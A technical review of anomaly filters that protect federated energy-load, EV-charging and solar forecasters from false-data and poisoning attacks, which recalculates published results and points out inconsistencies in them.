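Turowski, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Anomalies in Energy Time Series for Automated Forecasting*, tested a seasonal repair on real load data, though without federation. They inserted artificial anomalies into four years of quarter-hourly readings from one electricity customer. Imitation meter faults affected 5% of the data in one version, and unusual consumption affected 11% in another. They detected the anomalies, using a type of autoencoder for the faults, and replaced the flagged readings with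 values from a model of trend, season and holidays. Eight forecasting methods then predicted the next 24 hours of load.

Seven of the eight methods had their lowest RMSE after this repair when the anomalies were unusual consumption, but only four did when they were meter faults. Of the other four, linear regression did best on the unrepaired data, and three did best when the data was left unrepaired but suspect readings were flagged. Errors remained noticeably higher than with anomaly-free data in every case. This supports repair as a reasonable default for load data, but the benefit depends on the forecaster and the type of anomaly.

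### Half of the lost accuracy

In zone 102, the filter regained about half of the accuracy that the attack had cost. Errors are in kWh.

| Version of the data | MAE | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.39 | 5.32 | 0.9075 |
| Attacked | 4.41 | 6.28 | 0.8707 |
| Filtered | 3.98 | 5.79 | 0.8883 |
| Recovery rate | 42% | 51% | 48% |

Babayomi and Kim report a recovery rate only for R², at 47.9%. The other two rates are independent calculations from their published errors. After filtering, the MAE was still 18% above its clean value and the RMSE 9% above. Babayomi and Kim also say that the attack raised the RMSE by 21.7%, but their figures give 18.2%.

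The abstract presents the 47.9% recovery as a result for the whole system, but it comes from one zone. The paper does not report clean and attacked results for zones 105 and 108, so their recovery rates can't be calculated. The researchers call the losses in zone 102 statistically significant without describing a test or any repeated runs. Training a network twice on the same data can give slightly different errors, and the filter raised R² by only 0.0176.

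Nor do they compare the LSTM with a trivial forecast. If demand in one hour has a correlation of ρ with demand in the next, and its mean and variance are stable, a forecast that simply repeats the last reading has

R² = 2ρ − 1

With a correlation of 0.95, this gives an R² of 0.90, close to the LSTM's clean score, so an R² of 0.9 doesn't by itself show that the network learned much about charging. When Li and colleagues used the Shenzhen data to forecast the share of busy chargers three hours ahead, repeating the last value gave an MAE of 0.049, against 0.058 for an LSTM. In another of their tests, the LSTM was clearly better at forecasting charging volume, with an RMSE of 45 kWh against 69.

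### Why zone 108 was hardest

The filter was usually right when it flagged a reading, but it missed many false readings. The first three columns of scores below are published results, and the last two are independent calculations.

| Zone | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | False readings missed, per 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.907 | 0.584 | 0.710 | 1.5% | 83 |
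| 105 | 0.955 | 0.591 | 0.730 | 0.7% | 82 |
| 108 | 0.859 | 0.354 | 0.501 | 1.4% | 129 |

Babayomi and Kim do not state how many readings they falsified, but the proportion can be estimated from their scores if every zone had the same number of false readings, a. In zone 102, the filter caught 0.584a false readings. Its precision was 0.907, so it must have flagged 0.644a readings, of which 0.060a were flagged wrongly. The same calculation gives 0.028a wrong flags in zone 105 and 0.058a in zone 108, for a total of 0.146a. The published false positive rate for all zones is 1.21%, so there were about 12a true readings in the three zones, or 4a in each. About one reading in five was therefore false. The assumption of equal numbers fits well, because it gives an overall precision of 0.913, the same as the published figure.

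The filter flagged about 11% of all readings. If the researchers had calculated the 98th-percentile threshold from the attacked record itself, only 2% of that record could have exceeded it. They must have used mostly clean data, as their description implies.

They suggest that zone 108 has natural demand spikes that resemble attacks. Such spikes would raise the percentile threshold and make the filter miss more attacks. Suppose the squared errors on normal data have a 98th percentile of 0.01 in a calm zone and 0.09 in an erratic one, both on the 0-to-1 scale. A false reading that differs from the autoencoder's reconstruction by 0.2 has a squared error of 0.04, so the filter flags it in the calm zone and accepts it in the erratic one. The percentile fixes the false positive rate, so it stays about the same in both zones. This happened in zones 102 and 108, where the filter raised false alarms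 at nearly the same rate but caught 58% of the false readings in zone 102 and 35% in zone 108. Zone 108's lower precision comes almost entirely from its smaller number of correct flags.

Quiet hours could have the same effect. If the attack multiplies a reading of 3 kWh by ten, the resulting 30 kWh may be normal for the afternoon, and a reading of zero stays at zero. In Li and colleagues' final dataset, a zone could have zeros in up to 30% of its hours. Zone 108 may have had more of these quiet hours, and counting each zone's zero and near-zero readings would help to separate this explanation from the one about natural spikes.

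Ordinary load has fewer such hours when measured across a substation or a city, because thousands of customers are never all idle at once. But a single household or small building can be almost as erratic as a charging zone, so the same filter's recall might vary as much between homes as it did between these zones.

### Spikes from a flood of network traffic

Babayomi and Kim describe the attack as a distributed denial of service, in which many computers flood a system with traffic until it stops responding. They used measurements of real network traffic, which averaged 33,000 packets per second in normal conditions and 350,500 under attack, a ratio of 10.6. They applied multipliers derived from such figures to create irregular spikes in the hourly charging volume.

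No physical mechanism links the number of data packets to charging energy, so a tenfold rise in packets doesn't make cars draw ten times as much energy or make a meter report that they did. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *denial of service (DoS)* as blocked access to resources or a delay to time-critical operations. *Quickest Attack Detection in Smart Grid Based on Sequential Monte Carlo Filtering* (2017) treats it as measurements missing from the central controller and distinguishes it from attacks that alter readings. *Security aspects in Smart Meters* (2023) likewise treats flooding as an attack on a meter's availability and false data injection as an attack on the confidentiality and integrity of its data.

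The terms sometimes overlap. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) includes floods among false data attacks on smart meters, but describes their effect as making critical meters unavailable. Flooding can still harm load forecasts, because lost or delayed meter data can significantly reduce their accuracy, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of Denial-of-Service and Time-Delay Attacks on Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (2026). But missing readings leave visible gaps in the record, so they can be found without an autoencoder and only need to be filled.

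A flood is also easier to detect in network traffic than in charging volumes. In *Future-Proofing Electric Vehicles Charging Management With Cyber Resilience*, Hamdare, Brown and colleagues (2026) ran slow denial-of-service attacks on a charging management system. They looked for signs of attack in the timing and window sizes of the packets, then used detection rules to block the attacker's address. In *Generative Self-Supervised Learning for Cyberattack-Resilient EV Charging Demand Forecasting*, Li, Leung and colleagues (2025) treat data poisoning and denial of service as separate problems for a charging forecaster, though they use an autoencoder to clean and reconstruct the data in both cases.

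The Shenzhen experiment simulates crude false data injection by replacing true readings with inflated ones, although Babayomi and Kim list false data injection and subtle manipulation as subjects for future research. Their results are relevant only to false readings that appear as large spikes. A simple upper limit, like the quartile rule used to clean the Shenzhen dataset, might have caught many of these spikes. Babayomi and Kim did not test one, so the benefit of using an autoencoder instead remains unknown.

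The damage was small for such a heavy attack. If someone multiplied a random fifth of the readings by 10.6, the average would rise to 0.8 + 0.2 × 10.6, or 2.92 times its true value. A forecaster that learned this average would overpredict by the same factor, but the MAE in zone 102 rose by only 1 kWh. The actual multipliers may have been much smaller. The spikes may also have come in runs, since Babayomi and Kim describe their target as "sustained" spikes. An LSTM could then learn that high readings follow high readings and normal ones follow normal ones, and still forecast well from clean inputs.

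The researchers attribute the limited damage partly to the natural robustness of distributed learning. They did not run a centralised model on clean and attacked data, or train a separate model for each zone, so they could not separate the effect of federation from that of the LSTM or the attack.

### Which data and which model?

The variance of the test readings can be calculated from the published scores as RMSE² / (1 − R²), and it must be the same for every model tested on the same readings. The values below, in kWh², are independent calculations. The centralised model was trained on the pooled records of all three zones, and Babayomi and Kim published two different sets of results for it in zone 102.

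| Model and data | Zone 102 | Zone 105 | Zone 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, clean | 305.5 | not published | not published |
| Federated, attacked | 305.4 | not published | not published |
| Federated, filtered | 300.3 | 189.2 | 175.9 |
| Centralised, filtered | 300.4 and 303.8 | 262.3 | 230.6 |

In zone 102, the clean and attacked runs have the same variance, apart from rounding. Large spikes in a fifth of the test readings would have raised it many times over. The researchers therefore seem to have scored the attacked model against true demand, which is the right comparison. The attack may have affected only the training period.

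The filtered run has a variance about 1.7% lower, which is too large a difference to come from rounding. The filter may have also run over the test period and flattened a few genuine peaks. If so, the test data differed slightly from the data used to test the other two models, and was probably easier to forecast, since sharp peaks are hard to predict. This would make the filter look better than it was.

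The same difference explains why recovery in zone 102 is 48% by the published R² scores, below the 51% by RMSE. With identical test data, recovery by R² would have been 53%.

It is less clear which model produced the forecasts. All clients have the same parameters after the server averages them, but Babayomi and Kim attribute the good results to each local model's ability to specialise in its own zone. The models could have specialised if they were tested after their last local training passes and before the next average. The figures would then describe three partly separate forecasters, and much of zone 102's loss could have come from its own false readings rather than its neighbours'.

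The attacked run used falsified records in every zone, so the experiment tested whether local filters help when every client is under attack and runs its filter honestly. It could not measure how false readings at one client affect the others, because no client had clean data.

The comparison with centralised training has further problems. Babayomi and Kim report that the federated model had a 54.9% lower MAE in zone 102, at 3.98 against 6.16 kWh. The reduction is actually 35%, and 54.9% is how much higher the centralised error was. They say in their results section that both models used the same filtered data, but in their description of the method they say that the centralised model used anomalous data "without preprocessing". If that description is right, the federated model had the advantage of cleaner data.

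In zone 105, the federated model's MAE of 5.22 kWh is also unusually close to its RMSE of 5.59 kWh, which happens only when nearly all errors are about the same size. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, the MAE would be about 80% of the RMSE, or 4.5 kWh. A forecast that was consistently about 5 kWh too high or too low would produce this pattern. One possible cause is a mistake in converting the scaled values back to kWh.

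The variances for zones 105 and 108 are 39% and 31% higher for the centralised model than for the federated one. Either the two models were tested on different readings in those zones, or some of the published scores are wrong.

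## Two-stage filtering of solar readings in a three-site microgrid

In the Shenzhen experiment, an autoencoder alone decided which readings to replace. *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Cyber-Resilient Microgrid Energy Management* (Babayomi and Kim, 2025) adds a second check to reduce the number of true readings flagged by mistake. Its system forecasts solar output, not load, for three sites in a microgrid, a local network of generators, batteries and consumers. Each site uses its forecast to decide when to charge its battery, so the researchers could measure the damage in money as well as in forecast accuracy.

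### An attack that resembles cloud

The attacker lowers the recorded solar output during chosen periods, either setting readings to zero, as a failed sensor might, or cutting them by 80% to 90%. On a scale from 0 to 1, a noon reading of 0.80 becomes either 0 or a value between 0.08 and 0.16. Thick cloud can cause similar drops, so these false readings should be harder to recognise than the inflated charging volumes in Shenzhen. The attack has no effect at night because the true output is already zero.

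As with the Shenzhen filter, this filter's performance on load data would probably depend on the client. A drop of this size would stand out at a substation, but in a single home it might only mean that the residents have gone out.

Babayomi and Kim gave the three sites attack probabilities of 15%, 12% and 10%, and stated that half of the data were false during the evaluation period. They falsified readings only in the first 80% of each record, which was used for training, and left the rest intact for testing. The forecaster was an LSTM with 64 units that took the past 24 time steps as input. They trained it for ten rounds of federated averaging, with 20 local passes in each. The attack again covered every site, so the experiment could not measure how one site's false readings affect the others.

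### The autoencoder's threshold

The autoencoder works as in Shenzhen, but with a different threshold:

τ = μ + 2.5σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reconstruction errors on clean data. If these errors followed a normal distribution, only 0.6% of true readings would exceed the threshold. But the scores are squared errors, which can't be negative and have a long upper tail.

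If the unsquared errors are normal with a variance of 1, their squares have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, which puts the threshold at 4.54. A true reading's squared error exceeds this threshold when the error is more than 2.13 standard deviations from zero, which happens 3.3% of the time. The published false positive rate for this stage is 4.0%, so the autoencoder seems to have flagged about as few true readings as the formula allows.

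### Fifty runs of the same forecast

For the second stage, Babayomi and Kim keep dropout on while forecasting, with a 30% chance of switching off each unit, and run the forecaster 50 times on the same input. Each run has different units missing and gives a slightly different forecast. The system then calculates the variance of the 50 results:

σₜ² = (1/50) Σₖ (fₖ(xₜ) − ŷₜ)²

where fₖ(xₜ) is the forecast from run k and ŷₜ the average of all 50. If the autoencoder has flagged a reading but its variance is in the lowest 10%, the system discards the flag and keeps the reading. Babayomi and Kim reason that a real anomaly should have both a high reconstruction error and an uncertain forecast.

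With five runs instead of 50, forecasts of 0.70, 0.71, 0.69, 0.70 and 0.70 have a variance of 0.00004. Forecasts of 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 have a variance of 0.02, which is 500 times as large. The system would be much more likely to discard a flag in the first case.

### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

The 50 runs measure how much the forecaster's prediction depends on which units are active, but they don't compare that prediction with the recorded reading. If the runs all predict about 0.70 and the meter recorded 0.08, their agreement makes the recorded value more suspicious, yet the rule would discard the flag.

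Other anomaly detectors use the spread in the opposite way. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, describe a system that raises an alarm when a reading falls outside the forecast's 95% interval,

ŷ ± 1.96η

where η combines the spread between dropout runs with the forecaster's typical error on separate data. With a forecast of 0.70 and an η of 0.05, the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.80, and a reading of 0.08 triggers an alarm. If η is 0.40, the interval starts below zero and the same reading passes. Uncertainty is thus a reason to withhold an alarm. An earlier Uber model without such intervals had raised many false alarms on holidays, when its forecasts were unreliable.

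Maleki Sadr, Zhu and Hu (2022), in *An Anomaly Detection Method for Satellites Using Monte Carlo Dropout*, also flag readings outside an interval. To reduce false alarms, they then check whether several successive readings fall outside it. Babayomi and Kim's diagram shows their own system excluding flags with high uncertainty, which would match this practice, but their text describes the reverse.

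The rule in the text can still be defended. The forecaster's inputs are recent readings, some of which may be false. If unfamiliar inputs make the runs disagree, close agreement suggests that the inputs look like ordinary data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) give some support for this in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, which proposed using repeated dropout runs to measure uncertainty. They trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had them predict far beyond the data. The predictions made no sense, but the wide spread between runs gave a warning that a single run did not.

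This warning proved unreliable in later tests. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained small networks on points from a known curve, leaving out the middle. The uncertainty estimates from two other statistical methods rose inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread between dropout runs stayed about the same everywhere. The spread did grow in the gap when they combined several networks trained from different random starting points, but that multiplies the computation needed for training.

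*The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) reports a similar failure in a network trained on handwritten zeros and ones, which gave confident answers for distorted images unlike either digit. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that duplicating the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence supports a forecast.

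The size of the forecast also affects the spread. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, showed that in a simple one-layer network with K units, the variance between runs is

K p (1 − p) ȳ² / (K − Kp + p)²

where p is the chance of switching off a unit and ȳ the average value that the network has learned to predict. With the microgrid's settings of 64 units and a 30% chance, the standard deviation is about 8% of the forecast. A forecast of 0.80 then has 256 times the variance of a forecast of 0.05. Verdoja and Kyrki saw the same scaling in a larger network, although further layers after the last dropout can weaken it.

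If the solar forecaster behaves this way, the lowest variances will belong mostly to forecasts near zero. Many of these are for the night, when the attack can't change a reading, so discarding those flags would remove only false alarms. During the day, the rule could fail badly. An attacker who sets several hours of readings to zero also corrupts the forecaster's inputs, so the forecast may drop towards zero too. If it does, the forecast will vary little between runs, and the system will discard the flags and keep the false readings.

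### Fewer false alarms and more missed attacks

The table gives the published detection scores before and after the dropout check. The last column is an independent calculation of the share of false readings that those scores imply.

| Site and filter | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Implied share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1, autoencoder | 0.509 | 0.770 | 3.89% | 5.0% |
| Site 1, both stages | 0.621 | 0.547 | 1.35% | 3.9% |
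| Site 2, autoencoder | 0.490 | 0.713 | 4.11% | 5.2% |
| Site 2, both stages | 0.591 | 0.497 | 1.42% | 4.0% |
| Site 3, autoencoder | 0.520 | 0.682 | 3.98% | 5.9% |
| Site 3, both stages | 0.614 | 0.478 | 1.26% | 4.0% |
| Average, autoencoder | 0.506 | 0.722 | 4.00% | 5.4% |
| Average, both stages | 0.609 | 0.507 | 1.34% | 4.0% |

On average, the dropout check raised precision from 51% to 61% but reduced recall from 72% to 51%, and the F1 score fell from 0.596 to 0.553. The check still did better than discarding flags at random, which would have left precision at 51%.

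Based on precision and recall, about 51 of every 100 flags the autoencoder raised were correct and 49 were wrong. The dropout check kept about 36 of the correct flags and 23 of the wrong ones. It discarded the rest, including about 15 flags on readings that really were false.

These numbers conflict with the description of the method. A rule that discards the lowest 10% should remove 10 of every 100 flags, not 42, unless the researchers calculated the cut-off over all readings and flagged readings were unusually common below it. The drop in wrong flags is 54% when calculated from precision and recall, 66% when calculated from the false positive rates in the table, and 70% in the abstract.

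In their discussion, Babayomi and Kim give another set of averages, with recall falling from 63.2% to 53.6%. The 9.6-percentage-point difference is the additional share of attacks missed because of the dropout check, though they describe it as the share that the system misses. In total, the system missed 46% of false readings by these averages and 49% by the table.

They accept the lower recall because they think removing true readings harms training more than leaving false ones in. But the filter interpolates flagged readings instead of removing them. Suppose three successive true readings are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.66. If the filter wrongly flags the middle one, it replaces 0.64 with 0.63, an error of 0.01. If it misses an attack that cut 0.64 to 0.064, the error is 0.576. False alarms cause larger errors on days of broken cloud, when neighbouring readings differ, but a single missed attack at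 noon can still cause more error than dozens of false alarms.

Babayomi and Kim did not report results for a forecaster trained on data filtered by the autoencoder alone, so it is unknown which error matters more or how the dropout check affects forecast accuracy.

### Did the filter recover 93.7% of the lost accuracy?

The main forecasting results are below. The variances and the recovery rates for MAE and RMSE are independent calculations that use the same formulas as the Shenzhen checks.

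| Version of the data | MAE | RMSE | R² | Implied variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1202 | 0.1631 | 0.816 | 0.145 |
| Attacked | 0.1797 | 0.2705 | 0.343 | 0.111 |
| Filtered | 0.0816 | 0.1328 | 0.786 | 0.082 |
| Recovery rate | 165% | 128% | 93.7% | |

The filtered model has both a lower RMSE and a lower R² than the clean one, which is impossible if they were scored on the same test readings, because a lower RMSE would then give a higher R². If the three RMSE values were correct and came from the same readings, recovery measured by R² would be 119%, whatever the variance of those readings. The 93.7% figure therefore comes from scores on different test data or from at least one wrong number.

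The variances fall from clean to attacked to filtered data. This could happen if the attack and the filter had also changed the test period, since cutting high readings can reduce the variance of solar output and interpolation flattens peaks. Such changes would contradict the statement that the test data stayed intact.

The training times also suggest that the runs may not have used the same data. The clean run took 19.9 seconds, the attacked run 14.7 and the filtered run 13.7. Babayomi and Kim attribute the shorter filtered run to filtering shrinking the dataset, but interpolation keeps the number of readings the same, and the attacked run, which had no filtering, was also shorter than the clean run. If the attacked and filtered runs used a shorter stretch of data than the clean run, their test periods may have differed from its test period too.

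Babayomi and Kim instead suggest that the errors were lower than with clean data because the filter removed ordinary measurement noise along with the attacks. Some smoothing can help a forecaster, but the two-stage filter wrongly flagged only 1.3% of true readings, and smoothing so few is unlikely to cut the MAE by 32%. Noise removal also can't explain why R² fell while RMSE improved.

### Five percent false or fifty?

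The detection scores imply that between about 4% and 6% of readings were false, not the stated 50%. If half had been false, the autoencoder's precision would have been 95%, not 51%, at the same recall and false positive rate. The dropout check would have raised precision only to 97%, while missing many more attacks.

Nighttime hours could explain part of the gap. If the attack covered 12% of all hours and half of those were dark, it would change only about 6% of readings. But the implied shares of false readings don't follow the order of the attack probabilities. Site 1 had the highest probability and, by the autoencoder's scores, the lowest share. The implied share also changes when the dropout check is added, although both filters should have been scored on the same readings.

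The forecasting results fit a much larger attack. Suppose false readings average a tenth of their true value, and the forecaster learns the average of the true and false readings. If half the readings are false, its forecasts would be 45% too low. With the variance of the clean data and an assumed mean output of 0.3, this would raise the RMSE from 0.163 to about 0.27, close to the published value. If 5% are false, the RMSE would rise only to 0.165.

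If the attack changed half the data, though, the filter's success would be hard to explain. At a recall of 51%, about a quarter of the training readings would still be false after filtering. By the same calculation, forecasts would be 22% too low and the RMSE would be about 0.195, above the published 0.133. Babayomi and Kim say most of the missed readings were close to normal values. This is plausible for early morning and late afternoon, when readings are small and cutting them by 90% changes little. But even harmless misses would not bring the error below its level on clean data. The detection scores and forecasting results may come from attacks of different sizes.

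### The same clean score at every site

Results for the individual sites raise further doubts about the clean baseline.

| Site | R² clean | R² attacked | R² filtered | RMSE clean | RMSE attacked | RMSE filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7927 | 0.4108 | 0.8283 | 0.1698 | 0.2665 | 0.1320 |
| 2 | 0.7927 | 0.1674 | 0.8665 | 0.1868 | 0.2969 | 0.0956 |
| 3 | 0.7927 | 0.2327 | 0.6264 | 0.1613 | 0.2833 | 0.1622 |

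All three sites have a clean R² of 0.7927, although their RMSE values differ. This would require the variance of each site's output to be exactly proportional to its squared forecast error. More likely, someone copied one value into all three rows. Site 2's attacked R² is also identical to its attacked MAE, 0.1674, which may be another copying error.

The measures conflict most clearly at Site 3. Its filtered RMSE is within 1% of the clean value, but its R² fell from 0.79 to 0.63. On the same test data, such a small change in RMSE should have barely changed R².

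The overall results don't always match the site results either. The overall filtered MAE and RMSE match what pooling three sites with equally long records would give. But the overall attacked MAE is 0.1797, while the highest at any single site is 0.1696. An average can't exceed all of its parts, so the overall and individual results must come from different runs or different data.

Babayomi and Kim attribute the differences between sites to how volatile their loads are, and describe site 3's "residential consumption profiles" as sensitive to interpolation. But the forecaster predicts solar output, which depends on the sun and the weather, not on what residents consume. Their explanation would be relevant to a load forecaster, but this experiment did not test one.

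The improvement over the attacked model is better supported than the comparison with the clean one. The share of variance that the forecasts left unexplained, 1 − R², fell from 0.657 to 0.214 overall and by at least half at every site. This measure adjusts for the lower variance of the filtered test data. A filter that caught only about half of the false readings therefore seems to have repaired much of the damage, though the published figures aren't enough to determine how close it came to full recovery.

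### What the false readings cost

Babayomi and Kim passed each forecast to an energy management system, which scheduled the batteries to reduce grid costs and peak load. The last two columns of the table show recovery rates. The individual R² rates were calculated independently and differ slightly from the published rates of 101.7%, 117.8% and 69.4%.

| Site | Clean cost | Attacked cost | Filtered cost | Added cost regained | Lost R² regained |
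|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $235,186 | $264,686 | $257,732 | 24% | 109% |
| 2 | $159,330 | $188,338 | $178,101 | 35% | 112% |
| 3 | $24,937 | $37,124 | $29,800 | 60% | 70% |
| All | $419,453 | $490,149 | $465,633 | 34.7% | 93.7% |

The attack raised the total cost by 16.9%. The filter then cut it by 5%, or $24,515, leaving it 11% above its level with clean data. Site 3 recovered the smallest share of its lost accuracy, but the filter removed the largest share of its added cost. Sites 1 and 2 supposedly had better forecasts after filtering than with clean data, yet they paid 10% and 12% more.

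The dollar amounts are too large for ordinary homes, although the system diagram depicts the sites as homes. Babayomi and Kim project annual savings of over $89,000, so the experiment must have covered about 100 days. Site 1 would then have spent around $2,350 a day, enough to buy nearly 12,000 kWh at 20 cents per kWh. Either Site 1 was a large commercial site or the figures contain a unit error.

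### Why accuracy and cost can diverge

Measures such as RMSE penalize a forecast equally for being too high or too low by the same amount, but the two errors can cost a battery's owner different amounts. Suppose a battery holds 10 kWh and tomorrow's solar surplus will be exactly 10 kWh. With a correct forecast, the owner leaves the battery empty overnight. With a forecast of 2 kWh, the owner buys 8 kWh overnight at 15 cents each, then has to sell 8 kWh of surplus at 5 cents each, and loses 80 cents. With a forecast of 18 kWh, the error is also 8 kWh, but the owner leaves the battery empty and loses nothing.

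The microgrid attack lowers the recorded output, which pushes forecasts in the direction that costs money in this example. Any false readings the filter misses push them the same way, so the remaining errors could be smaller than those of the clean model but more expensive.

Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, measured this kind of divergence when there was no attack. They used solar data from a microgrid in Milan and load data from car charging at a workplace. They trained one set of forecasters to minimise squared error and another to minimise the microgrid's running costs, then compared the two sets over 64 days.

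When the microgrid could import up to 18 kW and the load was known in advance, the cost-trained solar forecaster had a 57% higher MAE than the accuracy-trained one but a 26% lower total cost (€1,795 against €2,426). The accuracy-trained forecaster more often left the microgrid short of power, which carried a heavy penalty.

The cost of a forecast error also depends on the limits of the equipment. When Saleptsis and colleagues used accuracy-trained forecasts for both solar output and load, the cost was €132 higher than with perfect forecasts for a 40 kW grid connection and €1,088 higher for an 18 kW connection. The larger connection let the microgrid make up for most forecast errors by buying electricity from the grid.

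Dimd, Völler and Midtgård (2026), in *The Impact of PV Generation Forecast and Multi-Objective Control Policy*, found a smaller mismatch between forecast accuracy and cost at a solar plant in Trondheim, Norway. Over two months, the grid cost was €40.43 with an LSTM forecast, €38.03 with a forecast that repeated the latest reading, and €37.25 with a perfect forecast. The LSTM had a 6% lower RMSE than the forecast that repeated the latest reading, but Dimd and colleagues measured it only 15 minutes ahead, whereas the controller planned 24 hours ahead. The controller also tried to limit grid imports and battery wear, not just cost.

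These results make the gap between 93.7% and 34.7% plausible, but they don't prove that cost asymmetry caused it. If the filtered forecasts at sites 1 and 2 were scored on easier test data, they may not have been better than the clean ones, and the higher costs would be less surprising. Babayomi and Kim also scheduled the batteries with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that may not make full use of a better forecast. Running the same heuristic on the actual solar output would show how much of the remaining $46,000 better forecasts could save.

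## What a filter misses and what it wrongly removes

The filters tested on car charging and solar output, rather than load, each caught about half of the false readings. The attackers in both experiments made large changes and did not adapt to the filter. A more careful attacker could get more false readings through. A filter also replaces some true readings, which could make forecasts worse even when nobody attacks.

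### Small errors in the same direction

A filter that flags readings too far from their expected values can miss smaller errors that all push the average in the same direction. Suppose the filter accepts any reading within 10% of the expected load. If the errors are spread evenly between −10% and +10%, most of them cancel, and the average of 1,000 readings will typically be wrong by only about 0.2%. Collecting more readings reduces this error further. But if every reading is 8% too high, the filter flags nothing, and the average stays 8% too high however many readings are collected.

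In a federation that combines ten clients with a plain mean, one client with an 8% upward bias would make the shared forecast about 0.8% too high. If all ten had the same bias, perhaps from a fault in a type of meter they all use, the forecast would be 8% too high. Both figures assume that the clients share one scale, because min-max scaling by each client would cancel a constant percentage error.

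Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, 2018) measured how much harm an attacker can do by planning for a filter. They added 3% of false examples to the training data of simple text classifiers, then separately tested five filters that each removed the most unusual 5% of the data. A spam detector's error still rose from 3% to 24%, and a film review classifier's error rose from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that were not designed to get past a filter failed against the same defences.

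The attacker coordinated the false examples so that each looked ordinary, and they could still fit the trained model reasonably well. Koh and colleagues doubt that better detectors alone would solve the problem. They argue that even a perfect model of normal data can't always stop an attacker from shifting the data's averages with plausible values.

These error rates don't apply to load forecasting. The classifiers were linear, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. When the defender trained the classifier differently from how the attacker expected, the filter that removed badly fitted examples prevented much of the damage. Koh and colleagues also note that an attack on a neural network might fail if training starts from different random parameters.

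*Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) describes small changes to the load data used to train models that optimise power station output rather than forecast load. The changes stayed within a bound chosen to avoid detection, but the models still produced settings that were too costly or that the grid could not carry out.

According to Xiao and Weng, autoencoders can miss physically consistent false data in state estimation, just as older residual checks do. A load autoencoder learns only which daily load curves are plausible. If a faulty clock records Sunday's readings as Tuesday's, every value is genuine and the curve resembles those in the training data. A filter that receives only the 24 readings has no basis for flagging them, though one that also receives the weekday might.

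The best defence against small, lasting errors is to test long averages as well as single readings. If a home's daily load varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 10%, an 8% error on one day is within the normal range. The 28-day average should have a standard deviation of only about 1.9%, so a lasting 8% error would be more than four standard deviations from the expected value. The real margin would be smaller because deviations on successive days are correlated. A new electric heater would also produce the same signal as an attack.

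Two detectors for ordinary load data use longer patterns in this way. Yue, Hong and Wang warn that coordinated attacks can defeat existing outlier detection, and designed their method to detect long runs of false readings. Chen and colleagues combined an autoencoder with seasonal patterns and tested it on New England load data from 2012 to 2014, with attacks that imitate normal fluctuations. They report a detection accuracy of 98.98% and a rise in the forecast's R² from 0.9053 to 0.9851. If both R² values come from the same test data, the RMSE fell by 60%. But they used four typical attack scenarios, and an attack designed to evade their filter would be a harder test.

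### When the reference data are already false

If 50 of 1,000 reference readings are false and have the highest reconstruction errors, only 20 readings, all false, exceed a 98th-percentile threshold. The other 30 false readings fall below it, and later false readings with similar errors will also pass. The false positive rate drops from 2% to about zero, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would think the filter had improved.

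A threshold of the mean plus 2.5 standard deviations, as in the solar experiment, fails more gradually. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the threshold on clean data was 4.54. If 5% of the reference readings are false and have a squared error of 25, the threshold rises to 15.7. The filter still removes those readings, but it now accepts errors of up to 4.0 standard deviations instead of 2.1.

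With enough false readings, the threshold passes them too. If a share p of the scores has one very high value S and the rest are close to zero, the threshold is

S · [p + 2.5 √(p(1 − p))]

This is greater than S once p exceeds 1/7.25, or 13.8%, however large S is. A second problem, which the calculation leaves out, is that an autoencoder trained on false readings may learn to reconstruct them.

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) tested how much a filter benefits from clean reference data. The filter removed images of handwritten digits that were too far from the centre of their class. They added false examples equal to 30% of the clean set, then compared a filter that was given the true centres with one that estimated them from the contaminated data. With the true centres, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, and they calculated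 an approximate upper limit of 7% for any attack. With estimated centres, an attack raised the error to 40%.

The filter with estimated centres could still be shown to protect this dataset when no more than 5% of the data was false. But only 3% false data raised the film review classifier's error from 12% to 23%, even when the filter had the true centres. A clean reference is therefore valuable but doesn't guarantee protection.

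Researchers often assume that a clean dataset exists. The filters in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), for example, start from one that the attacker can't alter. A utility could approximate such a dataset by inspecting some meters in person and recording their readings separately. Koh and colleagues point out that trusted data can be expensive, and that anyone with enough of it could train on it alone. But setting a filter's threshold takes less data than training a forecaster. Six weeks of hourly readings would include about 20 above the 98th percentile, enough to set a rough threshold for that season.

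A simpler remedy is to set the threshold as a multiple of the median error. In the example with 5% of readings false, the median unsquared error, and therefore the threshold, rises by only 6%, however large the false errors are. The limit based on the mean and standard deviation rose by 86%. The median fails only when about half or more of the reference readings are false, as they would be for a client whose whole history is false.

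### Heat waves, holidays and lockdowns

Real demand can look as unusual as an attack. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues, 2025) trains detectors on artificial rises and falls in household consumption, and lists unusual weather among the events these could represent. A detector that flags a heat wave is therefore working as intended. That may help someone looking for wasted energy, but a filter that "repairs" the same readings removes true information from the training data.

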